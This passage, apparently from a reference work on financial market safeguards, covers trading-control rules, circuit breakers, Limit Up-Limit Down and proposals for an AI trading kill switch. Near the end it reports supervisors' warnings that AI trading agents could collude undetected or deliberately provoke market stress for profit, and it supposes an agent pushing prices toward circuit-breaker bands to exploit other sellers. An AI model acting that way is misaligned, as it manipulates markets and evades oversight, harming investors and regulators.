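The American market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers and dealers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each firm must directly and exclusively manage these financial controls, even for customers' orders. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

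Knight was already subject to this rule in 2012. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

The EU's RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits on a trading program's orders, its positions, and the number of assets and exchanges it trades before using it. Britain has kept its own version of the rules. The firm must also test the program away from its live systems, and each year it must assess its controls. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time. ESMA says the head of the trading desk does not count as independent.

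ESMA's briefing followed a review of firms' controls prompted by the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. It is not legally binding, but it explains how supervisors should apply the existing rules to AI. Firms should account for the risks of signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when designing their controls, even if a conventional program sends the orders. ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the Act's list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

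The FCA's 2025 review of ten firms that trade with their own money found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Their testing was less consistent. Some firms used many stress scenarios and added new market crises soon after they happened, while others ran simple simulations or considered too few conditions. The regulator later asked two of the ten for attestations, or formal assurances, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

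### What the required tests leave out

The most specific stress test in RTS 6 checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A selling rule with a feedback gain of 1 could easily pass this capacity test, because processing its orders quickly does not reduce their effect on the price.

RTS 6 also requires firms to test that their programs do not contribute to disorderly trading, which could justify using a reactive simulator. But it doesn't set a maximum amplification factor or specify how many copies of the program to include. ESMA describes it only as good practice "when feasible" for a firm to measure the price impact of its orders during the day and update its limits accordingly. A firm can therefore comply without estimating how far its program would deepen a crash.

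Firms can also include their controls in such a simulation. For example, a tester could set ten simulated market makers to shut down after a 3% fall, then repeat the run with their thresholds spread between 2% and 6%. If the market crashes only in the first run, the shared threshold contributes to the risk of a crash, even though it protects each firm that uses it.

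## Pausing the whole market

A firm's own controls can't stop other firms from selling, but an exchange can stop everyone at once by refusing to match orders. A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that does this after a large price move, whichever program or person is selling.

### How the American pauses work

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes |
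| Market-wide circuit breaker, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | Trading in all shares stops until the next day |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | Offers to sell a share reach its lower price band, or bids reach its upper band, and stay there for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes |
| Futures pauses, such as CME's Stop Logic | Waiting stop-loss orders would push the price beyond a set range | Trading in that contract stops for a few seconds |

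American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The version in force on 6 May 2010 required a 10% fall in the Dow to halt trading, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have been enough. Under today's rule, the S&P 500's 8.58% fall at about 2:45 p.m. that day would have passed the 7% threshold and halted trading for 15 minutes. That threshold has halted trading on four days, all in March 2020.

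Limit Up-Limit Down covers individual shares and ETFs. The exchanges began to phase it in during 2013 as a response to the 2010 crash. It sets two prices for each share and forbids trades outside them:

lower band = reference price × (1 − p)

upper band = reference price × (1 + p)

The reference price is the average price of the past five minutes' trades. It changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%, and no more than once every 30 seconds. For shares above $3, the price bands are 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in width in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

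If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40.00, the bands are $38.00 and $42.00, so nobody can sell at one cent, as some investors did in 2010. If the lowest offer drops to $38.00, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price. Trading continues if they do; otherwise, the exchange that lists the shares declares a five-minute pause and then reopens trading with an auction.

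The bands catch sudden falls much better than steady ones. If the share loses 40 cents a minute, the five-minute average stays about $1.00 above the current price. The 1% rule can widen that gap by up to 40 cents, which is still not enough to reach the band. The share could therefore lose 10% in ten minutes without a pause. A steady fall is certain to trigger a pause only if it reaches roughly 2% a minute.

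### Why a pause can help

A pause gives buyers time to arrive. In the thin order book at the start of this reference, a fund's 2,000-share sale pushed the price from $100.00 to $98.00. The book held bids for 1,000 shares at $99.50 or higher. If a pause brought in bids for another 1,000 shares at $99.50, the fund could sell all 2,000 at that price in the reopening auction and receive an average of 37 cents more per share.

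A pause also interrupts automatic selling. A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume sells nothing when volume is zero, and no new trade can trigger a stop-loss. The pause also gives staff time to check whether a price is real or a headline is true. In the Emulex case, Nasdaq halted trading in the shares while the company denied the false press release, and the shares regained most of their loss the same day.

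Sellers can also gather during a pause. The price at reopening depends on whether more buyers or more sellers have arrived, and a pause can't attract buyers who still think the price is too high. The E-mini's recovery after its five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, but it is one case, and late price reports for SPY cleared up at about the same time, which may also have helped.

### The 1,278 pauses of 24 August 2015

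On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The E-mini had already fallen 5%, its limit, before share trading began. Limit Up-Limit Down then paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. SEC staff described the morning in a research note that December.

SPY and the iShares Core S&P 500 ETF both track the S&P 500, but pricing failed so badly that SPY fell at most 7.8% below its previous close while the iShares fund fell about 26%. They owned shares in the same companies, so news about those companies can't explain the difference.

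As in 2010, market makers had trouble valuing the funds. Many of the shares the funds held had opened late or were paused, so a market maker who bought a falling fund could neither be sure what it was worth nor sell those shares to offset the risk. Bids for funds became scarce, the funds' prices fell to their lower bands, and more pauses followed. Some funds hit their upper bands as they recovered, so the rule also slowed the return to sensible prices.

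It is hard to say how much of the damage the pauses caused, because funds were already falling before many of the pauses began, and investors had sent many market orders to sell when there were few bids. The bands also prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010. The clearest fault was in the reopening auctions. Limits on the opening price could stop a share from reopening at a price that balanced buy and sell orders, and the share then soon hit a band again. The exchanges later changed the procedure to extend the pause and widen the permitted price range until the orders balance.

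### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. Under the rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day, and the market closed only a few minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January the index was down 7% about two minutes after the first halt ended, and the market closed after roughly a quarter of an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

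The two levels were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell immediately, because a further fall of that size would lock everybody in until the next day. The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow had fallen 350 points, about 4.5%. Within 25 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow's fall reached the next limit of 550 points, and the market closed early. The exchanges moved the levels much further apart the following year.

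Neither case proves that the breaker caused the second fall. Chinese investors were also worried about a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, so prices might have kept falling without a breaker.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Investors can't sell to limit their losses during a halt. Someone with $100,000 of shares and an $80,000 loan would have nothing left after repaying the loan if the price reopened 20% lower.

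Optimists therefore have to repay their loans before the halt begins. To do so, they must sell shares to pessimists, who will buy only at a low price. Investors expect this, so the price starts to fall before the halt is certain. Near the threshold, the breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The breaker still narrows the range of prices over the whole day, so it can limit the deepest fall while making a smaller one more likely.

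The model's investors fear being unable to trade for a long time, so a five-second pause should cause little fear and a closure until the next day should cause the most. This fits what happened in China, although the cases also fit a simpler explanation, that bad news kept arriving.

The theory is hard to test because a price near its limit has usually been falling for some other reason, and falls often continue for a while anyway. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) allowed for this momentum when they studied Taiwan's daily price limits. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such acceleration in Spanish shares, for which reaching a limit led to a short auction. A short auction gives traders much less reason to hurry than a limit that can block trades for the rest of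 the day, so both results may be right.

In a 2021 report, a working group of American exchanges and trading firms found no significant sign of a rush to trade before the March 2020 halts. However, three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush. The index also fell further after two of the halts, closing down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March without reaching the 13% level. News about the pandemic caused these falls, so there was no reason to expect a pause to reverse them.

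The evidence favors short pauses with widely spaced triggers over long closures. It doesn't show which threshold is best, because market-wide halts are rare.

### When only part of the market stops

A pause works badly if sellers can trade the same thing somewhere else. Suppose two exchanges each hold half of a share's depth, and sellers have a combined feedback gain of 0.5. If one exchange pauses and all the sellers move to the other, they face half the depth, so their price impact doubles. The gain rises to 1, which is enough for the fall to sustain itself. Limit Up-Limit Down avoids this within American share trading because it stops a share on every exchange at once. The New York exchange's slow mode in 2010 applied only to its own trading, so sellers could still go elsewhere.

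The same problem arises between related products, such as futures, options and ETFs. A market maker whose hedge is in a paused market has good reason to withdraw from the one that is still open, as on 24 August 2015. During the sterling crash of 2016, CME's pauses cut off prices that some dealers' programs relied on, while trading in pounds continued elsewhere.

No exchange could pause all currency trading between dealers. Crypto exchanges trade day and night, and no common rule makes them pause together. A crypto exchange that paused alone would take on a new risk, because it could not carry out forced liquidations through its order book until trading resumed. If a trader has $1,000 behind a $10,000 position and the price elsewhere drops 15% during the pause, the position loses $1,500, and someone else has to cover the remaining $500. A pause is therefore safer where traders borrow less.

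### Do these pauses suit AI agents?

The American bands suit a crash in which fast programs push a price down within seconds. Language-model agents may take minutes to decide and reach the market at different times, so their combined selling can look like a steady decline. This is why the exchange pause never started after the false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

The bands are also widest for the shares in which an agent-driven crash is most plausible. A small company's share priced above $3 usually has a 10% band. In the simulation with 400 agents, the headline lowered the price by 9.6%, and even an instant drop of that size would not reach the band.

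An exchange could add a slower trigger, such as one that compares the price with its level 30 minutes earlier. A share that lost 1% a minute would then reach a 10% limit after about ten minutes. But the exchange would also pause trading more often after genuine bad news, when the price ought to fall.

A pause can cause sell orders that would have been spread out to arrive together when the market reopens. In the simulation, 400 agents with 300 shares each made their decisions at staggered times over 240 seconds. If all of them decided to sell, about 500 shares a second would reach the market. A five-minute pause is longer than that cycle, so every agent could decide during it and all 120,000 shares could arrive in the same auction, though buyers would also have had time to gather. A tester can measure this effect by including the exchange's pause and auction in a reactive simulator. The agents'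 prompt should mention the halt, because they may treat it as bad news.

### What supervisors fear

Supervisors worry about trading agents that sell together and about agents that gain from disorder. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), warned in a May 2024 speech that trading agents could make markets more volatile or collude in ways that evade detection, according to a summary in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In April 2025, the committee said models might learn that stress increases their profits and "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events", according to a press report archived in News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*.

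That possibility matters for circuit breakers because their rules are public. An agent that profits from volatility could learn to push a price towards its band, so that other traders hurry to sell before the pause, and then buy from them. No supervisor has reported a case of this.

Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The two statements are compatible because the first was about what firms were doing in 2025 and the second was about what agents could do.

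American officials have similar concerns. Lawmakers raised the subject with the SEC in June 2026. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that reliance on AI models could lead to herding and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The Fed had just reported that 87% of the contacts it surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system. The reasons included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in their earnings, so the figure doesn't measure concern about trading agents.

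### A market-wide kill switch

Breeden raised the idea of stopping AI trading across a whole market in her June 2026 speech. She said research could explore whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker, that could restrict or halt everyone's trading if "faulty AI models" caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly reported that the organizations involved were considering this, but in the speech it is one of three possible remedies to study, along with making markets resilient enough to cope with AI agents and giving agents objectives that include public policy goals. Breeden did not propose a threshold or say who would operate the safeguard.

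Using the word "faulty" in a rule would be a problem. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), a summary of the FPC's November assessment, notes that liquidity pressures could arise even when each AI system follows its intended objectives. Hardly any system malfunctioned on 6 May 2010 either. A switch that required proof of a fault might never operate, and one triggered by price alone would be an ordinary circuit breaker.

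The research Breeden referred to is BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which the BIS Innovation Hub launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It compares language models acting as portfolio managers with managers that follow written rules, in a controlled market simulation, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS's project outline also includes examining amplification under stress and exploring ways to influence the agents' behaviour, both of which are directly relevant to a kill switch. The partners have not yet published results. Portfolio allocation is slower than order-by-order trading, so the simulation may be more useful for understanding why agents herd than for deciding how long a pause should last.

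In January 2026, British MPs on the Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England and the FCA for taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI risks. The Bank rejected this criticism in a letter that Parliament published in April, citing its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Its summary connects this mainly with cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter reports that the FPC wants safeguards for agents in finance to develop as firms give the agents more authority.

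Other bodies have mostly focused on controls inside firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, consulted in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter describes 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. These could reduce the number of unsafe agents, but they don't stop safe ones from selling at the same time. Members of the AI Consortium, a British group of AI experts from industry and academia, suggested in its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that predefined circuit breakers may suit some higher-risk uses. They meant controls that firms would build into their own systems.

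The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* recommended that authorities and trading venues consider whether AI requires new circuit breakers or changes to existing ones, and that they review their margin rules.

### The case against a special switch for AI

No authority sees every agent's positions as they change. The main American audit trail covers orders in shares and options but not futures, and firms have until the next morning to report them. European order records identify the algorithm behind an order, but not the language model, if any, that produced the decision. A retail customer's agent may send orders that look like the customer's own. An authority could require firms to label agents' orders, but it would have to decide whether a person who always approves an agent's suggestions counts as a human trader.

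An authority that doesn't know what the agents are doing could make a crash worse by stopping them. The table shows two hypothetical markets in which an outside sale lowers the price by $1 and all other traders have a combined feedback gain of 0.6.

| | Agents sell as the price falls | Agents buy as the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' feedback gain | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total fall if the agents keep trading | $5.00 | $1.67 |
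| Total fall if the switch stops them at the start | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The switch halves the fall in one market and makes it 50% deeper in the other. The agents' behaviour may also change during a crash, as it does when market makers reach their limits. Pausing the whole market means nobody has to identify the agents, but it also stops the people and programs that would have bought.

Any halt prevents investors from selling when they want to. If a stock reopens 8% lower, someone who was waiting to sell $10,000 of it has lost $800, and may also have owed money to a lender during the halt. Others benefit because the halt keeps them from selling at the lowest price. A halt for AI agents alone would be harder to defend, since their customers would be unable to sell while everyone else still could. Letting those customers sell by hand would be fairer, but many of them might then sell at once, which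 the halt was meant to prevent.

AI agents may also trade too little to justify a special switch. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter reports that 46% of firms used agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2%, or about two firms, used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general and doesn't measure trading volume, but its results are consistent with the FPC's judgement that agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions.

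This is a good argument against building a market-wide AI switch now, but a weaker one for leaving the bands on small shares as they are. A few hundred agents with the same holding could affect those shares long before AI trading affects the S&P 500.
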